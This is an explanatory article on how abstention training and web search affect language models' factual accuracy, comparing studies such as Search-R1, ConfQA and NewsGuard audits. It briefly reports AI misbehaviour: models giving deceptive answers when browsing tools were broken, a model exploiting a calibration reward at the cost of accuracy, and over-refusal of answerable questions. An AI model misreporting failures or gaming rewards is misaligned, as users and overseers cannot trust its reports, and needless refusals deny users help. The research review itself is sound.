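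Liang and colleagues' experiments with Abstain-R1, a small model that reasons before answering, suggest that the choice of training problems and rewards matters more than reasoning itself. The model declined most of the unanswerable questions in their main test once its reinforcement learning included such questions, which made it competitive on them with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. The comparison somewhat favours Abstain-R1, because its fine-tuning examples and most of that test come from the same groups of tasks.

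More recent reasoning models can also avoid guessing about obscure facts. A reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, at 17%. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest rate in October, is also a reasoning model. These results come from questions that have answers and a prompt that encourages abstention, so they don't overturn the AbstentionBench finding. But they make it unlikely that reasoning training always leaves a model prone to guess instead of saying "I don't know".

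### Obscure facts and unanswerable questions

A model has to assess its own knowledge to decline a question about an obscure fact, but it has to detect a flaw in the question to decline a problem with a missing number. Some training helps with both. R-Tuning, for example, also made LLaMA-13B refuse questions about invented animals.

That transfer makes sense if the model learned to refuse questions that contain unfamiliar names, as in the circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An invented animal has an unfamiliar name, but "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?" contains only familiar ones. Einstein accepted the prize, so a model that relied on familiarity alone could easily miss the false premise.

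Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was much better at catching false premises than at admitting ignorance of facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports that it got 60.1% of Anthropic's set of hard questions right and was unsure about 12.9%. It got the other 27% wrong, so it admitted uncertainty on only about a third of the questions it did not get right. A companion overview reports that it pushed back on false premises 80% of the time, the highest rate among the models compared. The two tests use different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

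Anthropic's July tests of Opus 5 also suggest that avoiding false answers from memory and checking documentation are separate skills. The model gave more false answers about obscure facts than Opus 4.8 did. In another test, a colleague gave Claude a faulty command for an unfamiliar software tool and asked it to do something similar. The correct response was to read the documentation before running anything, and Opus 5 did this better than any earlier Claude model, with a nearly perfect score. The model could consult documentation in this test, whereas on a closed-book question it can only answer or abstain.

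A developer who needs a model to catch faulty questions should therefore test for that directly. Anthropic runs separate tests for false premises and for requests that mention missing material, such as an attachment the user never sent.

### What developers disclose about the training

Anthropic's June system card states that the company trains Claude to answer when it is confident that it knows the answer and to decline otherwise. The card doesn't explain the training method, which could involve written refusals, a reward for abstaining, a penalty for errors or some combination. Meta's 2024 account of Llama 3 is much more specific about its method.

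The test results don't show what causes a model to abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon's low share of wrong answers might come from a penalty for errors, confidence training, or a filter that withholds weak answers. Successive Claude models also differ in training data and general ability, so a change in how often they abstain could have several causes. Researchers can isolate the effect of a training method only by changing it while keeping the starting model and questions the same, as Wei and colleagues did when they compared two-valued and three-valued rewards.

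## Looking answers up with web search

The closed-book scores above come from chatbots with search switched off. With search on, a model that never learned who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point can find a page that names Oswin Tarrant and answer from it. Whether the answer is right then depends on which pages the search finds, whether they are accurate and how well the model reads them, as well as on what it learned in training.

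### How a search call works

A language model can only write text, so it can't open a web page by itself. Developers give it a format for requesting a search and write software that carries out the request. For the lighthouse question, the process might go like this.

1. The software puts a description of the search tool in the model's input, along with the user's question.
2. The model writes a search call, a short piece of text in the agreed format with a query such as "Harrow Point lighthouse architect".
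3. The software recognises the call, pauses the model and sends the query to a search engine.
4. The software adds the results to the model's input. These may be titles and short extracts, or the text of whole pages.
5. The model continues writing with the results in view. It can answer, search again with a different query or say that it found nothing.
6. Ideally, the answer cites the page that supports it, so that the user can check.

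The search doesn't change the model's weights. If someone else asks about the lighthouse in a new chat, the model has to search again.

### How Llama 3 learned to search

The model has to decide whether to search, what to search for and whether the results answer the question. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's team taught these skills in 2024, using Brave Search.

The team had Llama 3 write questions that it could not answer alone, such as ones about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Llama 3 also wrote the search calls, the software ran them, and Llama 3 wrote an answer from the results. The team removed about 30% of these examples because the call didn't run or the format was wrong. They also made examples that needed at least two calls, with written reasoning between calls.

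Human annotators then worked on harder conversations, including some where the tool did not return a satisfying answer. At each step they chose the better of two messages, or corrected one if both were bad, so they could fix a bad query separately from a bad answer. They could not edit the search results, which makes sense because a model has to work with whatever the search engine returns.

A model trained only on questions that need a search would probably search for everything. The team therefore added easy trivia and math questions that were answered directly, even though the prompt still offered the tools.

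This resembles the abstention data described earlier, with a search call in place of "I don't know". But the team seems to have chosen these questions by date and difficulty, not by testing what Llama 3 knew. An old, obscure fact that the model had never learned could easily belong to neither group.

### Rewarding searches that lead to right answers

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that good examples of searches are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning doesn't require them, because it needs only questions with known answers.

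In *Search-R1* (2025), the model reasons in writing and can search at any point by putting a query between two markers. It reads the results, reasons further and may search again before answering. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the reference and whether the model followed the required format. If a query leads to a right answer, training makes that query and the reasoning around it more likely. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, uses GRPO in a similar way and also needs no worked examples of the reasoning.

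Search-R1 improved two models' results by averages of 41% and 20% over methods that retrieved documents without this training. These are relative gains, so a baseline accuracy of 30% would rise to about 42% or 36%.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of having a search tool from the benefit of training with it. Without search, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered 15.5% of Natural Questions correctly. This rose to 34.3% when they only told the model how to search, and to 43.1% after training with Search-R1's method.

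Like the two-valued rewards described earlier, this one still favours a guess over "I don't know" when every search fails.

### The same model with search on and off

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with and without browsing when it released the model in 2025. GPT-5 had to give detailed answers about concepts and about particular people, places and things, and to write biographies. The older model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table gives the share of claims that were false.

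| Test | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| People, places and things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and other arbitrary facts. OpenAI found errors in nearly a quarter of o3's biographical claims with browsing off and in fewer than 6% with it on. But the newer model made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it, so a better model helped at least as much as search.

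Even a low error rate per claim can add up. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false and the errors are independent, a biography with 30 claims has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. The true error rates may also be higher than measured, because the grader checked claims against the same web that the model had searched, and a false statement that both found there would count as true.

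OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing on had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and news. The prompts were based on topics from ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI's newer *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure errors in conversations that users had flagged, but don't give separate results for browsing on and off.

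The updated version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports a more recent comparison, with tests from August 2026. It used 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs and 288 about things that had changed since, such as who currently holds a post. The models could search up to twice per question. For the results in the last column, separate software did the searching.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, separate search |
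|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

On older facts, search narrowed the accuracy gap between the small and large models from 23 percentage points to 6 for OpenAI's pair and from 32 to 12 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 with search did about as well as GPT-5 without it, and GPT-5-mini with search did better. Each search cost one cent.

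Search also made some right answers wrong. Haiku searched on 681 of the older questions. Searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right ones wrong, or about nine corrections for each new error. Another 143 answers were wrong with or without search.

### Searches that miss the answer

The models could not answer questions about the changed facts correctly from memory, yet they answered between 6% and 12.5% of them without searching and got all of those wrong. These missed searches account for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of each model's errors on these questions.

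In the other cases, the model searched and still failed. Kale had two annotators sort a sample of these failures by cause. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on changed facts, 44% came from a poor query, 40% from outdated or weak sources, and 16% from misreading good sources. Misreading caused at most about 17% of the failures for any model on either set, so the models failed mostly because they didn't find a good page.

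Sonnet was right 76% of the time when it searched once and 27% of the time when it searched twice. A model tends to search again when the question is hard or the first results are poor, so the lower figure doesn't mean the second search did harm.

The separate search looked up every question on Google and took the top two results. The same model summarised their titles and extracts, then answered from the summary. This very simple method got 85% to 91% of the changed facts right, so the information was usually easy to find.

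Always searching explains only part of that improvement. If GPT-5 had searched every time and succeeded as often as when it did search, it would have reached about 78%, well short of 91%. The rest must come from differences in the queries, the search engines or the way the results reached the model. A developer whose users ask about current facts has good reason to run a search every time rather than let the model decide.

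Accuracy also depends on which pages a model can search. Xuan and colleagues tested three small models, all trained with Search-R1's method, on SimpleQA Verified. The models got 35% to 42% of the questions right when they searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 70% to 85% when they searched the live web.

### False pages and fewer refusals

A successful search can still lead to a false page. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims spreading in the news. In August 2025, the ten chatbots it tested repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025).

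Over the same year, the chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| NewsGuard audit | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
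| Risk | 26% | 35% |

If the chatbots had answered every prompt in 2024, and had been wrong as often as they were on the prompts they did answer, they would have repeated false claims 26% of the time. By this estimate, about half of the increase came from answering more prompts and half from being wrong more often when they answered. The share of prompts that got an answer without the false claim also rose.

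The audit can't show how much of this was due to search because, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes, developers gave chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline during the same period. The Decoder reports that search did harm by leading chatbots to draw on unreliable sites and confuse century-old newspapers with similarly named Russian propaganda sites.

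Propagandists can also flood the web with copies of a claim. In 2024, the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. That is about 17,000 articles per claim. Someone who searches for the wording of a new false claim may find many pages repeating it before any fact-checker has responded. Blocking particular sites only partly solves the problem. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

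NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims it knows to be false, and some of its prompts imitate people trying to produce propaganda, so its rates don't estimate how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten such claims in January 2026 and found a rate of more than 28%.

A test from July 2026 was closer to how people look things up. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story both neutrally and in a way that assumed it was true. The chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. For example, when asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, all six rejected the premise.

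The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines. A search engine counted as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries rejected the false stories most of the time, while those from Microsoft's Bing usually did not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

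NPR's results can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's audits, because NPR left out the prompts that ask for propaganda and counted muddled answers as failures. But NPR's results suggest that a chatbot with search can handle false pages fairly well if it checks where a claim comes from. When the journalists asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

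Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. In his experience the second answer is usually better, though this is not a measured result. Improvement is more plausible here than in the earlier "Are you sure?" experiments because a model with search can consult new information.

### Citations that don't support the claim

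A citation is useful only if the page supports the sentence it accompanies. NPR reports that a study from Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that its summaries sometimes combine several pages.

A citation can also make a false answer more convincing. When the journalists asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian sites had spread a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI's warning that it had found no official confirmation did not appear until the sixth paragraph. A user who looked for the report on the magazine's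 website would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

### Results that look relevant but aren't enough

Suppose a search for the lighthouse's designer returns a page about Robert Stevenson once visiting Harrow Point. The page is accurate and on the right subject, but it doesn't identify the designer. A cautious model that might have answered "I don't know" without search may now name Stevenson and cite the page as evidence.

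*Sufficient Context* (2024) first has a grader judge whether the retrieved text is enough to infer the answer. A language model then marks the response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. If the text was sufficient, a wrong answer suggests that the answering model used it poorly. If the text was insufficient, the answering model should usually have abstained or searched again.

Models can learn to admit when a search has failed completely. In some of GPT-5's training tasks, OpenAI switched off the browsing tool or made it return errors, and rewarded the model for saying it could not complete the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 9.1%. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that search was unavailable.

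Instructions in a prompt can undo some of this training. In a related test with missing images, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 54% of the time when the required format was loose and 89% when it was strict, as in "Only output an integer". A developer who wants a model to admit failure should therefore use an output format that allows it to do so.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that search makes models overconfident because a search that returns irrelevant pages produces no error message. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for its confidence without search, with search, and after reinforcement learning with search, and looked only at questions it got wrong in all three set-ups. Its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 90% and then 95% on Natural Questions, and from 86% to 91% and then 97% on HotpotQA.

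A tool for running code had the opposite effect. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% without the tool to 87% after training with it. A faulty program often produces an error message, which gives the model a reason to doubt its answer.

Other results on search and confidence are mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), which studies models that make forecasts, found that search helped in economics and sports but often had no effect or did harm in politics, science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

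Both findings can be true, because search can make more of a model's answers right while raising its confidence in the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-3B got 15.5% of Natural Questions right without search. If its confidence was about 88% throughout, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 72 percentage points. Xuan and colleagues measured a calibration error of 53 points for the model trained with search. The trained model was probably better calibrated overall, but its remaining errors were harder to spot.

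Kale reports that search made all four commercial models overconfident, but overconfidence alone doesn't explain the reported calibration errors. GPT-5-mini got 84.6% of the older questions right with search, so overconfidence could produce a calibration error of at most about 0.15, less than the 0.27 the paper gives.

### Training a search agent to report its doubts

Xuan and colleagues tried to reduce the overconfidence by adding a reward for accurate confidence to Search-R1. They first used RLCR's reward, which gives 0 to both right and wrong answers when the model reports zero confidence.

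They then tried a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart. With a stated confidence of *q*, the model earns

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a right answer
- −β₂*q*² for a wrong answer.

A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the reward is the same as giving 1 + β points for a right answer and subtracting β times the Brier score. It then belongs to the family of rewards that Che and colleagues recommend, in which being right counts for more than the Brier score.

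The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B when it searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |

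RLCR gave excellent calibration but roughly halved accuracy on Natural Questions. Xuan and colleagues see this as a sign that the model exploited the reward. Qwen3-4B's accuracy there also fell, from 45.7% to 28.5%, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B gained about 4 points. The separated reward avoided the large drop in accuracy and still made confidence more informative.

Even after this training, the 3B model's confidence on Natural Questions was off by an average of 30 percentage points, and a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 70% of the time. The study covered models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions with short answers, so it doesn't show how much the same training would help larger search agents.

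## Abstention training and web search compared and combined

A model that can't recall who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point can either admit it or look the answer up. Wei and colleagues tested both approaches on the same questions, running two small models with and without retrieved documents, before and after training with TruthRL, which penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The table gives averages over four question sets. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

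| Model and remedy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, neither | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, neither | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 55% |
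| Qwen2.5-7B, training | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 28% |

Training mostly reduced the number of wrong answers, while the gain from giving the models documents was mostly in right answers. The trained Llama gave 13 more right answers per 100 questions with documents than without, and the trained Qwen gave 19 more. For both models, the number of wrong answers changed by less than 2 per 100 questions.

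If a developer could use only one remedy, the better choice would depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. Abstention training scores higher than web search when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points for Llama, or 0.6 for Qwen. Using both scores higher still in almost every case. Qwen gave slightly fewer wrong answers with training alone than with both, but it also gave fewer right answers, so training alone would score higher only if a wrong answer lost more than about 11 points.

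Documents alone helped Qwen far more than Llama. Qwen answered fewer questions correctly without them, so it had more room to improve, and the two models ended up with similar accuracy. Llama also abstained less often when given documents. On MuSiQue, the set of multi-step questions, its abstentions fell from 24.8% to 14.5%, but its right answers rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%, because most of the lost abstentions became wrong answers.

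Before training, Llama also seems to have missed answers that were in the documents. After training with the two-valued reward, which encourages guessing, it got 52.2% right with documents and 36.7% without. Documents therefore added about 15 points, compared with 6 before training. Some of the benefit of combining the remedies probably comes from the trained model reading the documents better.

The experiment has several limits. The untrained models were already told they could say "I don't know", so they are more cautious than models without that instruction. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG questions. They also don't state whether they trained separate models for use with and without documents. If they did, the separate training runs also contribute to the differences between the rows for trained models.

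The model received stored documents rather than live search results. It was given up to 50 web pages for each CRAG question and passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the other question sets. It could not rewrite a poor query or search again.

Larger models may also gain less from the training. On CRAG with documents, it raised the score (right minus wrong) from 5.3 to 37.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 29.1 to 40.0 for Qwen2.5-32B.

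### Which remedy suits which question

Search is usually better than abstention training for obscure published facts, because the user gets an answer. In *ConfQA* (2025), a study from Meta, Llama-3.1-70B answered 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory and 78% with retrieval.

Questions about recent events also require search, and abstention is a poor backup for them. A model may be highly confident about who holds a post because its training data named that person thousands of times, even though someone else has since taken over. Checking the model's answers against old documents would label the fact as known. In Kale's tests, every answer the models gave about changed facts without searching was wrong.

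The public web probably doesn't contain private facts, such as what a user's sister earns, and a search may turn up someone else with the same name. The model should abstain unless the user has given it access to files that contain the answer. Questions about things that don't exist pose a similar problem, because a search engine will usually return pages about something else with a similar name.

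Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined from about 54% to 48%.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that drop. It declined to answer 61% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The next table gives averages for the other eight models, calculated from the published results.

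| Problem with the question | Example | Declined without search | Declined with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Who won the 2030 football World Cup? | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Search made most models only modestly worse on these questions, but they were already bad at noticing missing context, such as whether "Georgia" meant the country or the US state.

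How often models declined unanswerable questions depended heavily on what the search returned. Six models declined only 16% to 20% of these questions when all the relevant evidence appeared to support an answer, but 89% to 99% when all of it suggested that the question had no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer.

Xie and colleagues added a few examples of appropriate abstention to the prompt, which raised the share of unanswerable questions that the six models declined from 50.2% to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points.

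### Cost, delay, privacy and sources

Developers pay for abstention training once, and it adds no delay when people use the model. Meta's team needed 3,000 examples and 32 GPUs to train a 70-billion-parameter model. But developers need access to the model's weights and may have to repeat the training for each new version.

Answering a question with search takes more time and money. In Meta's test, the median response took 0.48 seconds from memory and 1.9 seconds with retrieval. Xie and colleagues measured cost in units of one generated token, counting each input token as a quarter of a unit and each search as 500 units. By this measure, search doubled the average cost of a correct response, from 382 units to 765. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which searches at length before it answers, used about 38,900 units.

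Poor sources make search more expensive because models keep searching. When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with noisy web text, the cost of a correct response rose to 3.6 times its original level for six models, although their accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

A web search sends a query to a search company, and the query may reveal an illness or a legal problem. A model that answers from memory doesn't have to send the question to anyone else, and a hospital could keep its questions private by running its own model on its own documents. Search gives the user sources to check, but it also makes the answer depend on whatever pages are online that day. News audits have found chatbots repeating false claims from such pages.

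### Searching when the model is unsure

Meta's study uses abstention to decide when to retrieve documents. The training works as follows.

1. Generate simple questions from DBPedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each question asks for one attribute of a person, place or thing. A third of the subjects are popular, a third are obscure and the rest are in between.
2. Have Llama-3.1-70B answer each question once.
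3. Have the larger Llama-3.1-405B compare the answer with the database.
4. If the answer is right, use the correct answer as the training response. If it is wrong, use "I am unsure about the answer".
5. Add an instruction to answer only if confident, and fine-tune the 70B model once on 3,000 of these examples.

Developers can include the instruction or leave it out when people use the model, and the table shows the effect of each choice. The CRAG results here cover 642 questions about facts that don't change, so they aren't comparable with those of Wei and colleagues.

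| Llama-3.1-70B | SimpleQA: right / wrong / abstained | CRAG: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0% / 35.9% / 44.1% | 58.7% / 25.7% / 15.6% |
| Original, with the instruction | 16.8% / 35.2% / 48.0% | 57.5% / 20.2% / 22.3% |
| Trained | 17.3% / 26.8% / 55.8% | 57.0% / 23.4% / 19.6% |
| Trained, with the instruction | 4.9% / 2.1% / 93.1% | 39.4% / 4.4% / 56.2% |

Together, the training and the instruction nearly eliminated wrong answers, but they also removed many right ones. On CRAG, the original model with the instruction scores 37.3 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, slightly more than the trained model's 35.0. The trained model does better when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.15 points. At a penalty of 3 points, it scores 26.2 and the original model −3.1.

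Over-refusal matters less if the system can look up whatever the model declines to answer. Meta's system always uses retrieval for questions about changing facts, such as share prices. For other questions, it starts the trained model and the retrieval at the same time. If the model answers, the software stops the retrieval and shows the answer. If the model responds that it is unsure, the software waits for the documents and passes them to an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, which uses them to answer the question.

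| When the system uses retrieval | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Median delay | CRAG: right | Wrong | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.0% | 35.9% | 0.48 s | 58.7% | 25.7% | 0.48 s |
| Always | 78.1% | 10.5% | 1.90 s | 61.1% | 23.8% | 1.90 s |
| When the model is unsure | 77.2% | 11.5% | 1.80 s | 62.3% | 23.5% | 1.28 s |

Retrieving only when the model was unsure gave almost the same accuracy as always retrieving. It cut the median delay by a third on CRAG but by only 5% on SimpleQA, where the model was unsure about nearly every question. It probably does little to protect privacy, because the software sends the query before determining whether the model will answer.

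*ConfQA* also mentions potential accuracy above 95%, which assumes that retrieval correctly answers every question the model declines. On CRAG, the trained model got 39.4% of questions right and declined 56.2%, for a total of 95.6%, but the real system got 62.3% right.

If the trained model behaved as it had in the earlier test, its own answers account for only 4.4 of the 23.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The other 19 came from the 56 questions it passed to web search, about a third of which still ended in a wrong answer. The training taught the system when to search, but the model that reads the documents has not been trained to abstain.

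### Agents that search too often

A search agent is a model that decides at each step whether to search again or answer. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one with a reward based only on the final answer. By step 50 of training, it searched on almost every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence to answer.

The obvious fix, subtracting points for each search, made the agent also avoid searches that it needed. Its accuracy fell, and training collapsed around step 250.

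Tang and colleagues instead have the model attempt each training question several times with search and several times without, and the results determine the next step.

- If at least two attempts without search are right, every search loses points.
- If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, only extra searches lose points. The limit is the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt.
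- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer, so an agent can't gain by guessing quickly. It also starts only after the agent has stopped improving on accuracy alone. Without this delay, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 48.7% accuracy on seven question sets, with 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, an earlier method that also tries to discourage wasteful searches, was about 1 point more accurate (49.8%) but used more than twice as many searches (2.19 per question). The new method still searched on 46% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 83% for Search-R1 and 100% for HiPRAG.

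A list of questions that need a search goes out of date during training, as "I don't know" labels do. The share of questions that the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When the team fixed the categories before training, the smaller model's accuracy was 3 points lower.

Some of the searches called "unnecessary" may be sensible, because a model that gets two attempts right could still get several others wrong. The method also doesn't reward the model for saying "I don't know" when every search fails.

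### Admitting that a search has failed

Ordinary training makes search agents less likely to say "I don't know". *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after ReSearch's training, which rewards only correct answers. On a small set of 80 questions, accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but abstentions fell from 19% to 4%, so wrong answers rose from 40% to about 45%, even though the model had become better at searching.

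Liu and colleagues' remedy gives "I don't know" half a point, but only when none of the attempts at a question is right. Gao and colleagues used a similar condition for models without search. Liu and colleagues also withhold this reward early in training, unless abstentions fall below 5%, so that the agent first learns to search. Later, they withhold it for questions where the attempts give many different answers, since the agent is still exploring.

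*To Answer or to Abstain* bases the reward for each question on *p*, the agent's chance of answering it correctly as estimated before this stage of training. Estimates below 0.05 count as 0.05. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns

1 − *p*^γ,

where a smaller γ encourages the agent to answer more. The researchers got their best results with γ = 0.2. An abstention then earns 0.13 on a question that the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one that it gets right 5% of the time. Abstaining pays better than answering when *p* is below about a quarter. During training, the software lowers the reward if the agent abstains more than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less.

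The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B in both studies, some of them calculated from other figures. The studies used different questions, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BAPO*: none | 51.7% | 48.3% | 0% |
| *BAPO*: only if every attempt fails | 50.5% | 35.9% | 13.6% |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*: none | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
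| *To Answer or to Abstain*: always 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*: set by question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Both methods prevented 12 to 16 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only 1 or 2 right answers. A fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many wrong answers as the reward set for each question, but it lost 4 more right answers.

Those agents had first been trained on worked examples of searching. Without that training, a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. In theory, this reward would make the agent abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. But when no attempt in a group is right, GRPO cancels out the size of the reward, as it can with penalties, so 0.05 encourages abstention as strongly as 1 would. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search will produce many such groups.

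The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment were mostly sensible, since the accuracy-trained version also failed on about 77% of the questions that the 7B agent declined. It answered the other 23% correctly, which gives a rough measure of over-refusal. Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on a stored copy of Wikipedia. Live web search may be harder because its results are noisier.

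Irrelevant search results can also make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* gave models questions they could answer from memory, along with ten irrelevant documents. The models often refused, and R-Tuning made this worse. R-Tuning's labels are based on which questions a model can answer without documents, so they don't train it to ignore irrelevant ones.

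Mixing good and bad documents into the training examples reduced the problem. The model learned to answer if it knew the fact or the documents contained it, and to refuse otherwise. But better refusals didn't always come with better overall accuracy, so the researchers also used the model's uncertainty to choose between answering with the documents, answering without them and abstaining.

A single useful document made confidence much more reliable. On an English question set, confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant documents, and 0.026 when one of the ten was useful.

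### An illustration: answer, search or abstain

The following numbers are invented to show how the choices fit together. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns 4*p* − 3 points on average, so the answer threshold is 0.75.

| Situation | Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Best choice |
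|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 60% | −0.6 | Search, or abstain |
| After a good search | 90% | 0.6 | Answer |
| After a poor search | 70% | −0.2 | Abstain |

Without search, the model should abstain and earn 0 points. A search that raises the model's confidence to 90% is therefore worth 0.6 points before deductions for searching. If the search raises its confidence only to 70%, its best guess has improved, but not enough to answer, so it should still abstain. If both results are equally likely, searching is worth 0.3 points on average, so the model should search if the money, delay and loss of privacy together amount to less than 0.3 points.

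Search can also be worthwhile when the model is sure enough to answer. With an 80% chance of being right, an answer earns 0.2 points on average, and a search that raises the chance to 90% adds 0.4. Meta's system would miss this gain if the model answered from memory. At 98%, even a perfect search could add only 0.08 points, so searching is rarely worth the wait.

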